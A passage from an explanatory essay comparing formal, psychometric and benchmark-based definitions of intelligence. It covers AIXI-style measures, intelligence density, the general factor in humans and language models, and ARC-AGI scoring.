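Suppose two rules fit the examples, but the stronger rule allows three decisions about unseen situations and the weaker rule allows five. A larger task that includes the examples might contain any combination of these decisions, so the stronger rule works for 2³ = 8 larger tasks and the weaker rule for 2⁵ = 32. If all larger tasks are equally likely, the weaker rule is four times as likely to generalise. In Bennett's experiments with binary arithmetic, weak rules generalised at between 1.1 and 5 times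 the rate of short ones. But the count depends on the vocabulary used to state the rules, much as program length depends on the reference machine.

### Definitions that reward results

In 2008 the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a measure of how small a target an agent can hit:

**optimisation power = −log₂ (outcomes at least as good ÷ all possible outcomes)**

"At least as good" means the agent likes the outcome at least as much as the one it got. If there are 1,024 possible outcomes and the agent gets its 16th favourite, the fraction is 1/64 and its optimisation power is 6 bits. Yudkowsky defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", not as optimisation power alone, so an agent has to hit targets in many fields, and its optimisation power is divided by the resources it uses.

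A difficulty with counting outcomes is that the world may do most of the work. Suppose an agent wants a ball to be at the bottom of a bowl, which is the best of 1,024 possible positions. The ball rolls there by itself, yet the agent gets 10 bits. The mathematician Vanessa Kosoy's later version avoids this by counting policies instead of outcomes:

**g(π) = −log₂ (probability that a random policy does at least as well as π)**

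A policy does as well as π if its expected utility is at least as high. Calculating expected utility requires a utility function, which assigns a value to every possible course of events, and a prior over environments. With the ball, every policy does equally well, so the probability that a random policy does as well as π is 1, and the agent scores 0 bits. It would score 10 bits if only one random policy in 1,024 did as well.

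In *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, Samuel Alexander compares agents through a vote among environments, decided by an ultrafilter, rather than giving each agent a number. For any two agents, either one wins or they tie, and if A beats B and B beats C, then A beats C. Margins don't matter, so earning 10,000 more reward in an environment helps an agent no more than earning 0.00001 more. Alexander defends this by pointing out that anyone could multiply all of an environment's rewards by 10,000 and leave it otherwise unchanged.

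Giving up numerical scores makes some theorems easier to prove. Suppose a team of two agents, A and B, acts like A if the first observation is an even number and like B if it is odd. Alexander proves that if A beats A′ and B beats B′, then the team of A and B beats the team of A′ and B′. Either the "even" environments or the "odd" ones can decide the vote by themselves, so comparing the teams reduces to comparing A with A′ or B with B′.

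An average doesn't guarantee this result. Suppose half the weight is on even environments and half on odd ones:

| Agent | Even | Odd | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.9 | 0.65 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |
| Team of A and B | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.40 |
| Team of A′ and B′ | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.50 |

A and B both beat their rivals, but their team uses each member where that member is weak. Alexander's theorem avoids this problem, but the team in it always ties with one of its own members, which is strange behavior for teams in general.

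### A definition based on computation

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, equates intelligence with measurable computation. A system's intelligence density is

**I(S) = log N(S) ÷ C(S)**

C(S) is the length of the program and data needed to specify the system. N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can produce. Two outputs are independent if knowing one doesn't allow a shorter description of the other.

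Choi's main example is multiplication. A table of all products of two-digit numbers has 10,000 entries and takes about 70,000 bits, so its density is 13.3 ÷ 70,000, or about 0.0002. The method taught in schools takes only about 800 bits, including the small multiplication table it relies on, so its density for two-digit numbers is 0.017. For thousand-digit numbers its density is about 8.3, because the number of possible problems has grown while the method has stayed the same length. Choi says a system "knows" a domain if its density grows without limit in this way.

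By this standard, a circuit built to add numbers of a fixed length doesn't know addition. Longer numbers would need a bigger circuit, so its density stays low. A short adding program does know addition, even if it gives the same answers as the circuit on every number the circuit can handle.

The definition does not require answers to be correct. Choi accepts that a system could have unlimited density and still give wrong answers, and calls such a system a poorly calibrated generaliser. A program that repeats whatever someone types is a harder case. Few people would call it intelligent, but it seems to qualify as knowing its domain, with a higher density than the multiplication method, because it is very short and gives unrelated outputs for unrelated inputs.

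### How they judge the four cases

Wang and Choi state some of these verdicts themselves, and Chollet denies that a frozen program is intelligent. The rest follow from applying the definitions:

| Definition | Lookup table | AIXI | Fast novice | Frozen expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Near the top if large enough | Top, on the same reference machine | Depends on how much reward it misses while learning | Depends on what its fixed skills earn |
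| Efficient learning (Chollet) | Zero if it stores solved tasks | Unclear | High | Zero |
| Adaptation (Wang) | Not intelligent | Not intelligent | Intelligent | Not intelligent |
| Weakness (Bennett) | Low, if it allows only what it stores | Below the best, since it prefers short rules | High, if it picks weak rules | Unclear, since it no longer picks rules |
| Efficient optimisation (Yudkowsky) | Powerful but very inefficient | Powerful but infinitely inefficient | Low until it has learned | High, if its skills are broad |
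| Share of policies (Kosoy) | Near the top, given suitable weights | Top, given suitable weights | As for universal intelligence | As for universal intelligence |
| Vote (Alexander) | Depends on the ultrafilter | Depends on the ultrafilter | Depends on the ultrafilter | Depends on the ultrafilter |
| Intelligence density (Choi) | Almost zero | No score, since no program can run it | Counts only what it knows already | High, if short rules cover many cases |

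The definitions rate the lookup table differently because universal intelligence ignores the resources an agent uses, while Choi's definition penalizes storage. Choi calculates the density of a table with a reply to every possible 100-word conversation in a vocabulary of 10,000 words. The table would have 10⁴⁰⁰ entries of about 1,300 bits each, so its density would be roughly 10⁻⁴⁰⁰.

Chollet's formula penalizes information and gives a table of solved tasks a score of zero, as he intended. But a table could instead list what the fast novice would do after every possible course of training. A short program could generate this table from a description of the novice, so the table contains hardly any more information than the novice does. It would also need the same lessons to reach the same skill. Chollet's formula therefore seems to give the table about the same score as the novice, while Choi's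 still gives it almost nothing.

Sritriratanarak and Garcia (2023), in *On a Functional Definition of Intelligence*, face a related problem. They want to judge intelligence purely from a system's inputs and outputs, but they also say that a lookup table can have perfect skill without any intelligence. If a table stores a program's responses to whole histories, no input-output test can distinguish the two until it goes beyond the stored histories. Their requirement that planning be timely excludes blind search, but not a table that can find its entries quickly.

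The dispute over AIXI is about computing power. Legg and Hutter called resource limits in a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong", because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources used. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't usually consider checking every possibility an intelligent way to solve a problem. His second point is stronger, because time limits may only be a convenience for testers.

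Wang also objects that AIXI's environment is a fixed probability distribution, so the agent's actions can change its rewards but not the environment. This objection is less convincing because, although the environment's rules are fixed, actions can change its state, as climbing does in Legg and Hutter's slide example.

Comparing the novice with the expert raises the old disagreement about whether intelligence is a capacity to learn or an ability one has now. Chollet's and Wang's definitions rank the novice higher, while Choi's ranks the expert higher and deliberately leaves out how a system came to know something. Universal intelligence adds up reward over an agent's whole life, so its ranking depends on when the rewards come, and the novice does badly in environments where most of them come early.

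Real systems don't always fit either description. A language model's weights may be fixed, but it can still pick up a pattern from its input text. Choi counts such models as knowing their domains. Sritriratanarak and Garcia consider a neural network so well trained that it can't improve on one class of inputs without getting worse on another. By their definition, it has stopped learning and would need more weights to start again. They conclude that unlimited learning requires unlimited storage, much as a Turing machine needs an endless tape. They still regard language models as partly intelligent, because they define intelligence as a combination of learning, knowledge and reasoning.

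### Which tasks count, and what kind of answer results

Two definitions that treated resource use and prior knowledge alike could still differ in how they weight tasks. Universal intelligence gives simple environments more weight, Bennett treats tasks as equally likely, and Chollet leaves the weights to whoever chooses the tasks. Yudkowsky asks for success across domains but doesn't say how much each domain should count. Wang sets no weights because he thinks an intelligent system has to deal with whatever arrives.

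Alexander leaves this choice to the ultrafilter, as he does the choices of how much to discount later rewards and how much risk to tolerate. To show why risk matters, he compares an agent with a version of itself that stops playing once it has earned a certain total. If environments never punish agents, the version that stops can't do better. If they do, stopping may avoid heavy losses, and which agent ranks higher depends on how one weighs safety against further gains. Alexander thinks a definition should leave unavoidable arbitrary choices open instead of building them in. This makes the choices visible, but people who make them differently will still disagree about which agent is more intelligent.

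His agents are also fixed functions that start afresh in every environment, so he considers the ranking unsuitable for people. The ranking does not cover a novice who applies lessons from one environment to the next.

The definitions also give different kinds of answer. Most give a number, but Alexander gives only an order. Wang accepts that intelligence comes in degrees and suggests that one system might exceed another by learning in more forms or adapting more efficiently, but he offers no scale. Choi offers both a number, called density, and a yes-or-no test for "knowing", which is whether density grows without limit. The number depends on how one describes the system, so storing a neural network's weights in 16 bits instead of 32 doubles its density. The test is more robust, because multiplying description lengths by a constant doesn't change whether density grows without limit. In this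 respect "knowing" is more like computability than most measures of intelligence are, but it doesn't rank one knowing system above another.

### Are any of these definitions equivalent?

Many pairs of definitions can't be equivalent, because they give opposite results for the same case. A large enough lookup table scores near the top on universal intelligence but near zero on Choi's density. Making these two agree would require changing one of the definitions.

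Universal intelligence and Kosoy's measure come closest. If Kosoy's formula uses the same environments and weights as universal intelligence, and utility is total reward, then a policy's expected utility is its universal intelligence. Kosoy's measure gives an agent a higher score when a randomly drawn policy is less likely to do at least as well. If agent A has more universal intelligence than agent B, every policy that does at least as well as A also does at least as well as B, and so does B itself, which does worse than A. So if every program has some chance of being drawn, a random policy is less likely to do as well as A than as well as B, and A scores higher on Kosoy's measure too. Under that condition, the two formulas put all computable agents in the same order.

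The gaps between agents' scores can still differ in size, since two agents with nearly equal rewards may have many or few policies between them. The agreement also depends on both definitions using the same weights. If the reference machine changes in only one of them, the two can rank agents differently, just as two versions of universal intelligence can.

Universal intelligence also generalises Solomonoff's theory of prediction. Suppose an agent's only actions are guesses about the next bit, the guesses don't affect later bits, and the reward for each correct guess is fixed in advance. The agent can do no better than guess the more probable bit each time. If AIXI considers only environments like this, it makes the same predictions as Solomonoff's method. So prediction is a special case of acting, which is a weaker relationship than equivalence. Leike and Hutter showed with their dogmatic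 prior that the guarantees for prediction don't carry over to acting in general.

Other definitions are less closely linked. Choi calls universal intelligence complementary to intelligence density. He suggests that it measures "understanding", the capacity to find a suitable mechanism for each new environment, while density measures what a fixed mechanism already knows. This distinction may be useful, but if he is right, the two formulas measure different things. In 2019 Alexander left open whether his theorem about teams holds for universal intelligence, but he noted that one could rig a reference machine to give very little weight to environments with an odd first observation. The team would then score about the same as its "even" member, much as it does under his vote.

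Wang doesn't expect the definitions to converge. He sorts them by what they take from the human mind, which may be its structure, behaviour, problem-solving capability, separate functions or general principles. He compares these to views of a mountain that looks like a range from one side and a cliff from another, though people often assume they are parts of a single whole. All describe human intelligence, but a system built to match one needn't match the others. Progress in copying the brain, for instance, may not produce a better problem-solver.

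The published replies to Wang also propose different changes to his definition. Crosby and Shevlin (2020) suggest giving task success a slightly larger role, which would bring the definition closer to how people speak about animals and human experts, and would make it easier to count the frozen expert as intelligent. Stone (2020) asks for a wider definition in *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, while Thórisson (2020) adds a qualification to Wang's in *Discretionarily Constrained Adaptation Under Insufficient Knowledge & Resources*. Wang's online book, *A General Theory of Intelligence*, has a version closer to Crosby and Shevlin's proposal, describing intelligence as the ability to achieve goals with insufficient knowledge and resources.

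Carnap's four criteria haven't settled the matter either. Wang used them to argue for defining intelligence as adaptation under insufficient knowledge and resources. Chen took the same criteria from Wang's paper but favored a different definition, which combines the ability to predict the future with the ability to benefit from those predictions. Wang had already explained that researchers usually agree that all four criteria matter but can still favor different definitions, because a definition that does better on one criterion often does worse on another, and each researcher decides how much weight to give them.

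## Can tests of human ability supply the definition?

Psychologists have measured intelligence for more than a century without agreeing on what it is. They give many tests to many people, look for patterns in the scores, and try to measure whatever causes the strongest pattern. This approach starts from data and needs no reference machine. If the same pattern appeared in every kind of mind, it might provide the definition that the formulas have failed to provide.

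### How correlations become a general factor

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. Psychologists call this the positive manifold and measure it with correlations. A correlation of 1 means that two sets of scores rise and fall exactly in step, and 0 means that they have no linear relationship. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2023) puts the average correlation between human mental tests at about 0.45 to 0.50.

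Psychologists use factor analysis to try to explain a table of correlations with a few unobserved dimensions, called factors. Spearman used one factor. Each test has a loading, which is its correlation with the factor, and if the tests have nothing else in common, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings. Suppose the loadings are 0.8 for vocabulary, 0.7 for arithmetic and 0.6 for puzzles about shapes. Then vocabulary should correlate with arithmetic at 0.56 and with the puzzles at 0.48, and arithmetic should correlate with the puzzles at 0.42. In practice, psychologists start with the correlations and find the loadings that fit them best.

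Squaring a loading gives the share of a test's variation that the factor accounts for. In this example the shares are 64%, 49% and 36%, or about 50% on average. The general factor, g, typically accounts for 40% to 50% of the variation in human test scores.

One factor rarely explains all the correlations between tests. Two vocabulary tests, for example, correlate more strongly than g alone would predict. In 1993 John Carroll surveyed decades of studies of these correlations and arranged abilities in a hierarchy, with g at the top, broad abilities below it and narrow ones at the bottom. The Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory combines this hierarchy with earlier work by Raymond Cattell and John Horn. A recent version has about sixteen broad abilities, including fluid reasoning (solving unfamiliar problems), short-term memory, visual processing and processing speed.

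None of this requires a theory of intelligence. The results also don't depend on one particular set of tests. Krakauer (2026) reports in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* that general factors from separately constructed sets of tests correlate with one another above 0.95, and that g strongly predicts job performance, educational attainment and health. By Carnap's criteria, g is reasonably exact and very fruitful.

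### A summary or a cause?

Krakauer distinguishes psychometric g, a statistic that summarises correlations, from psychological g, a single capacity that causes them. Spearman thought the cause was a kind of mental energy. Others have suggested efficient neurons or a particular network in the brain. The statistic is well established, but several theories explain it without any single capacity.

The oldest is Godfrey Thomson's sampling theory, from 1916. Suppose the mind has 100 small, unrelated processes, each stronger in some people than in others, and each test draws on a random 50 of them. Two tests will share about 25 processes, half of what each one uses, so their scores will correlate at about 0.5. Psychologists find similar correlations in people, yet no process in the example affects every test.

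Process overlap theory also relies on shared processes, but it gives a special role to the ones that control attention, which people use in many tests. Mutualism explains the correlations by how abilities develop. A child with a larger vocabulary can learn more from a science lesson, and the lesson adds to the child's vocabulary. If abilities help each other grow in this way, they will become correlated even if they were unrelated at the start.

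All these theories predict positive correlations, so finding such correlations doesn't show which theory is right. If one of them is right, g resembles a price index, which summarises prices but doesn't cause them to rise. An index can be useful, but it depends on which items it includes. A definition of intelligence based on g would be stronger if g were a single capacity, because researchers could then look for that capacity in an animal or a machine.

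### A robot and a 960-line program

Some AI researchers have used the tests directly. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, Bringsjord and Schimanski (2003) start from the proposal that being intelligent means excelling at every intelligence test that psychologists have established and validated. They soon call this inadequate. Their research programme, psychometric AI, aims for at least solid performance on a wider range of tests, including tests of mechanical ability and of artistic and literary creativity. In one creativity test, people have to think of unusual uses for tin cans.

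Requiring a machine to do well on every test answers the old objection that engineers could prepare it for one narrow task. Bringsjord and Schimanski point out that the Wechsler test for adults includes questions such as why car tyres are made of rubber, which call for common sense and ordinary language. But their own robot, PERI, shows how far preparation can go. It solved the test's block-arranging task and could work out any pattern in under a second. They say they did not design it to think as people do.

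The definition also depends on which tests psychologists have established so far. As with Legg and Hutter's example of randomness, a machine could pass every existing test but fail one developed later.

A program from the same year shows how little a good score can require. Sanghi and Dowe (2003), in *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests*, wrote about 960 lines of code that looked for keywords such as "next" and "sequence" and then tried standard patterns. They ran it on twelve IQ tests:

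| Test | Program's score |
|---|---|
| Eight tests by Hans Eysenck | 95 to 112.5 |
| A.C.E. | 108 |
| Testedich.de | 84 |
| A test from Norway | 60 |
| I.Q. Test Labs | 59 |
| **Average of all twelve** | **96.3** |

The average person scores about 100. Yet the program could only continue series of numbers or letters and find missing parts of words. Sanghi and Dowe hadn't programmed it to handle pictures, directions, comparisons, codes or odd-one-out questions. When it couldn't attempt a question with four options, they gave it a quarter of a mark, the average score from guessing. They also rewrote most of the questions by hand so the program could read them.

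The average overstates the program's ability, because two thirds of the tests came from one author whose questions suited it. Even the scores above 100 are almost no evidence of what else the program could do. We can expect a person who continues number series well to have a better than average vocabulary too, because the two abilities are correlated in people. That inference fails for this program, which has no vocabulary beyond a word list.

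In 2011, after IBM's Watson won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to have experts develop a new set of IQ tests for a computer. He doubted that anyone would accept soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that Sanghi and Dowe's program had already taken up the challenge. But Detterman's proposal was harder than that, because in its stricter version programmers could not add data or algorithms afterwards to suit the questions.

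### From letter series to tests for any agent

Even a perfectly secret IQ test would compare machines with people. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute scale. They argue that a score relative to a group suits machines badly, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the whole group changes as technology improves.

José Hernández-Orallo had already tried to build one by calculating how hard each question was. In 1998 he and Neus Minaya-Collado described intelligence as "the ability of explanatory compression", and their work led to the C-test. A typical question asks for the next letter in this series:

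a, a, z, c, y, e, x, …

The answer is g. The odd-numbered letters run backwards through the alphabet from a to z, y and x, while the letters between them move forward two places at a time through a, c and e.

The C-test grades a series by a version of Kolmogorov complexity that also counts running time. It adds a program's length in bits to the base-2 logarithm of the number of steps the program takes, so a 20-bit program that runs for 1,024 steps has a total of 30. The complexity of a series is the lowest total among the programs that print it. Unlike ordinary Kolmogorov complexity, this is computable. Once we have found one program that prints the series, we only need to try programs with fewer bits than its total, and we can stop each one when its running time pushes its own total higher. The test also leaves out a series if another explanation of similar complexity gives a different next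 letter.

People found the more complex series harder, and their results correlated well with their scores on an ordinary IQ test. This is encouraging, because the grading didn't use any data about people. But the grading still uses a reference machine, and the series are so short that changing the machine could change their order of difficulty. A program that specialises in letter series could also score highly on the C-test, just as Sanghi and Dowe's program did on some IQ tests.

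In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and Dowe therefore proposed a test in which an agent has to act. It resembles universal intelligence, with changes that make it practical. Rewards can be negative, and the environments are balanced so that acting at random earns zero on average. No action can trap the agent permanently, which rules out Leike and Hutter's heaven and hell. The environments become more complex when the agent does well and simpler when it does badly, so the tester can stop at any time and still have an estimate.

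In 2011, Javier Insa-Cabrera and colleagues used a simplified version to compare people with Q-learning, the lookup-table method that Legg and Veness also tested. Each environment was a small group of connected cells in which one object left rewards and another left punishments, and the player had to learn where to move. The people and the algorithm earned similar scores.

Few would conclude that Q-learning is about as intelligent as a person. One likely problem is that randomly generated environments almost never contain other agents, although people use much of their intelligence to deal with one another. Hernández-Orallo and his colleagues suggested filling the environments with agents that evolve together. This might bring the results closer to our intuitions, but the choice of environments would then depend on a view about which kinds of world matter.

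### A general factor in language models

Researchers can check, without designing a new test, whether AI systems show a positive manifold of their own, meaning that their scores on different tests all correlate positively. In *Defining Intelligence*, Gignac and Szodorai (2024) propose using "general intelligence" for this pattern in machines, as psychologists do for people, rather than for a human level of ability. Under this definition, a group of weak systems can have a strong general factor.

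Ilić and Gignac looked for a general factor in large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text. They started with 3,862 models from a public database and removed near-copies until 591 remained. They used twelve tests covering school mathematics, professional knowledge, reading and everyday reasoning. The correlations between test scores were all positive, averaging 0.73, and a general factor accounted for 65.6% of the variation. Both figures are higher than those found in people.

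Part of the difference comes from the tests. Some had thousands of questions, and fatigue doesn't affect models, so chance had less effect on the models' scores. But the six shortest tests still had an average correlation of 0.63. None of the tests was spatial, which probably made the factor look stronger. However, even the verbal parts of the Wechsler tests correlate with each other at only 0.55 to 0.60.

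The human hierarchy did not carry over so well. Ilić and Gignac had expected four broad abilities below the general factor: fluid reasoning, quantitative knowledge, reading and writing, and specialised knowledge. That structure gave impossible results, including negative variances. They settled on a general factor with a single group below it, which combined reading with specialised knowledge. Since they chose this structure after seeing the data, it needs checking on other language models. They also note that their reasoning tests were not very good, which may explain why no reasoning factor appeared.

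The general factor correlated at 0.54 with the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training. This suggests that the factor arises simply because developers who can afford bigger models tend to make them better at everything. Ilić and Gignac leave open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, meaning what the models learned in training.

### What a few models can show

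Krakauer asked whether the factor changes over time. He collected scores for 39 models released from 2019 to 2025 on 14 benchmarks, though more than half the scores were missing. Nineteen models had complete results on five benchmarks, which cover general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and advanced science. The first principal component, the weighted total that captures the most variation in scores, accounted for 90% of that variation.

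Some of the correlation between tests comes from models' general improvement over time. For example, two older models might score 20 and 30 on one test and 30 and 20 on another, while two newer ones score 80 and 90 on the first and 90 and 80 on the second. Within each generation, the model that does better on one test does worse on the other, but across all four models the tests correlate at 0.95. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%, so most of the pattern remained.

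He also divided the models into four periods and used four of the benchmarks:

| Period | Models | First component |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 to early 2023 | 3 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 64% |

Krakauer links the fall from 92% to 64% to the arrival of models that work through long chains of reasoning before they answer. The explanation is plausible, but four models are too few to support it. Krakauer shuffled the scores to see how large a first component could arise by chance. With seven models and four benchmarks, shuffled scores reached 64% about one time in twenty. Chance results that large are even more likely with four models, and he says this last period can't be tested.

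The evidence for a smaller decline is a little better. On the five benchmarks, the first component's share fell from 92% in the second period to 77% in the third, with seven models in each. Krakauer calls this a real divergence between models. His shuffling test shows that each period has a general factor, but it doesn't show that the two percentages differ by more than chance. A single model can also have a large influence. Adding DeepSeek V3 rotated the first component by 6.4 degrees, while most other additions rotated it by one to three.

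Krakauer's claim that the general factor hides trade-offs between skills is weaker than it looks. After he removed the first component, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks were negative, with an average of −0.24. But the five benchmarks count almost equally in that component, so removing it leaves each model with five remainders that add up to roughly zero. If these remainders are equally variable, their average correlation must be about −0.25 whether or not the skills compete. It is more interesting that competition mathematics still correlated positively with advanced science, and school arithmetic with programming.

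Krakauer's data are good evidence that models that do well on one of these benchmarks have tended to do well on the others. The data can't yet show whether that tendency is disappearing.

### Human abilities as a checklist

Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025), in *A Definition of AGI*, use human psychology without looking for a general factor in machines. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI whose mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of a well-educated adult. They take ten abilities from the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, give each a weight of 10%, and adapt human tests to measure them. A score of 100% means AGI. They published results for two of OpenAI's models:

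| Ability (10% each) | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **27%** | **57%** |

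These scores don't show how newer models would perform. They also depend heavily on how much weight each ability gets. If knowledge, reading and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities shared the remaining 40% equally, GPT-5 would score 74%. If storing long-term memories counted for 30% and the other nine abilities shared the rest equally, it would score 44%. Hendrycks and colleagues acknowledge that other weights could be reasonable. They also warn that a system could score 90% while being unable to form any lasting memories, and they recommend publishing the score for each ability.

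The weights don't affect the definition, however, because with any weights above zero, a system scores 100% only if it gets full marks for everything. The choice of abilities and the level needed for full marks do affect it. Hendrycks and colleagues say that 100% represents someone who has mastered everything tested, which is more than most people with a degree have done. A deaf professor would lose marks for auditory processing, but nobody would say that she lacks general intelligence. The checklist describes a particular kind of complete human performance, and a system could fall short of it for reasons that have little to do with intelligence.

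*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the more basic objection that standard procedures make a human test repeatable without establishing that it measures the same thing in a machine. Hendrycks and colleagues give an example of how it might not. Users often make up for a model's lack of long-term memory by pasting a large amount of material into its context window, the text it can take in at once. People use separate abilities to hold a few digits in mind and to remember last month's meeting, but a model with a very large window can use it for some of what each ability does.

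### Measuring what tasks demand

Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, also borrow from human psychology, but they drop categories such as working memory and processing speed, which they consider not very informative about AI systems. Those two categories make up a fifth of the AGI score.

They first wrote 18 scales for what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or understanding other minds. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 and above, with written descriptions and examples of the levels. They then had the language model GPT-4o rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with those of five people.

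They then tested 15 language models. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it has a 50% chance of success, counting only questions that make no higher demand on any other scale. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural science. It got 62% of the relevant questions right. Repeating the hardest ones many times would push that average below 40%, but its ability would stay at 4.3 because its success rate at each level would not change.

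These profiles can explain particular failures. If a model's abilities on four scales are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a question's demands are 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because the second demand exceeds its ability. Zhou and colleagues also trained simple programs to predict success from the demand ratings. These programs predicted better on unfamiliar tasks and benchmarks than methods that used the text of the questions.

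A score on these scales doesn't depend on who else took the test, which is a clear advantage over IQ and factor analysis. Zhou and colleagues point out that the factors researchers found in language models changed within months as new models came out. But the scales still depend on human judgement, because people decided which demands to include and what separates level 3 from level 4. Zhou and colleagues say there is no ground truth for the levels. The method also produces 18 numbers with no rule for combining them, so it can be used to predict what a system is likely to do but doesn't measure how intelligent the system is.

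### Does the same factor mean the same thing?

To compare groups with a test, psychologists need it to have measurement invariance, which means that members of different groups with the same level of the underlying ability can expect the same score. An English vocabulary test lacks this property for native speakers and recent immigrants, because an immigrant with equal verbal ability will score lower. IQ tests also lacked it for people and Sanghi and Dowe's program, but in this case they overstated the program's ability. It scored as well as an average person without having most of the abilities that produce such a score in people.

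Finding a general factor in both groups doesn't solve this. Researchers have reported general factors in dogs, mice and orangutans as well as people and language models. A general factor in dogs means that dogs who do well on one task tend to do well on others. It doesn't put dogs and people on the same scale, and the causes may differ. For instance, Thomson's overlapping processes might explain the factor in people, while model size and training data might explain most of it in language models.

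A general factor also describes only differences within a group. If everyone tested can recognise a face equally well, face recognition won't contribute to the factor, however much intelligence it takes. If everyone tested were an identical copy of one brilliant person, their scores would not vary and there would be no factor to find, though each copy would be as intelligent as the original. A general factor therefore can't be what makes an individual intelligent, although the capacity that causes it, if one exists, might be.

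Turing's definition has no such dependence on a group. Whether a function is computable does not depend on which other functions anyone has examined.

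## Can benchmarks and thresholds for general AI settle the matter?

AI researchers usually use benchmarks to compare systems. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, so a system's score, unlike a general factor, needn't depend on which other systems took the test. Defining "intelligent" as doing well on the right benchmark would be convenient.

A benchmark could serve as a definition only if all intelligent systems, and no others, scored well on it, even when developers had aimed at the test. Legg and Hutter's example of randomness shows how hard this is, since anyone who knows the checks for randomness can build a patterned sequence that passes them. The result also couldn't depend on how someone ran the test. Researchers could never replace the benchmark on the grounds that unintelligent systems were passing it, because they would then be relying on some other idea of intelligence.

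### Construct validity

Most test designers aim for a more modest goal, construct validity, which is the degree to which a test measures the property it is said to measure. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) is a review of 445 language model benchmarks by 29 experts. It divides each benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, for example, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve school arithmetic word problems, and the metric is whether the answer exactly matches the correct one. A high score is good evidence of reasoning only if the problems require it and the metric detects it.

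The review found weaknesses in almost every paper. About 78% of them defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. Many benchmarks reuse questions written for people, which can make scores misleading. For example, an exam that bans calculators uses easy numbers, so a model's score on it won't predict its performance on larger numbers, where language models struggle.

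Bean and colleagues recommend defining a phenomenon before building a test for it. This is good advice, but it means a benchmark can't supply the definition, because we can't check whether a test measures intelligence without already having some idea of what intelligence is.

### The ARC tests

The ARC-AGI series follows this advice better than most. François Chollet published the first version in 2019 alongside his definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The test-taker must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Every task has its own rule, so memorising old answers shouldn't help. The tasks require only what psychologists call core knowledge, such as basic geometry and the idea that objects persist.

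The second version, released in March 2025, kept the grids but required longer reasoning, with rules to apply in sequence or symbols to interpret. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the series, people take about 300 seconds per task on average, compared with 30 seconds in the first version.

The third version consists of small video games without instructions. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells and takes one action at a time. The foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) lists four abilities the games are meant to test: exploring, modelling how the game works, working out the goal, and planning how to reach it.

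Scores on all three versions started low, and they rose much faster on the later two than on the first:

| Version | Early score | GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 (2019) | About 20% (contest winner, 2020) | 98.5% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (March 2025) | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 (March 2026) | 0.5% (Claude Opus 4.6, March 2026) | 100% on an adapted setup, 70.3% on the standard one |

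Mowshowitz (2026) quotes the 70.3% from ARC Prize in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. The other November figures come from ARC Prize's *Results*. In 2025 the forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used o3's result as evidence that human-level AI was not close, but eighteen months later scores on the benchmark no longer supported that conclusion.

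### How the games turn efficiency into a number

ARC-AGI-3 scores an AI system on each level by dividing the number of actions a typical successful person needed to finish it by the number the system needed, then squaring the result. If the person took 10 actions and the system took 20, the system gets 25% for that level. If it took 100, it gets 1%. Later levels count for more, and the final score is the average over all the games.

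The designers square the ratio to penalise inefficient play more heavily. This can change which of two systems comes first. Suppose there are two games. System A matches the human number of actions throughout one game and takes four times as many in the other, while System B takes one and a half times as many in both:

| System | First game | Second game | Average of ratios | Average of squares |
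|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.25 | **62.5%** | **53.1%** |
| B | 0.67 | 0.67 | **66.7%** | **44.4%** |

B is ahead without squaring, and A is ahead with it. Chollet's definition doesn't tell us which average to use.

The score also leaves out most of the resources a system uses. The designers acknowledge that one could count data, time, computing power or risk, but they made what they call an "opinionated decision" to count only actions. A system that thought for a year before each move would lose no points. Counting only actions makes it easier to compare systems with people, but it doesn't settle Wang's dispute with Legg and Hutter about resources.

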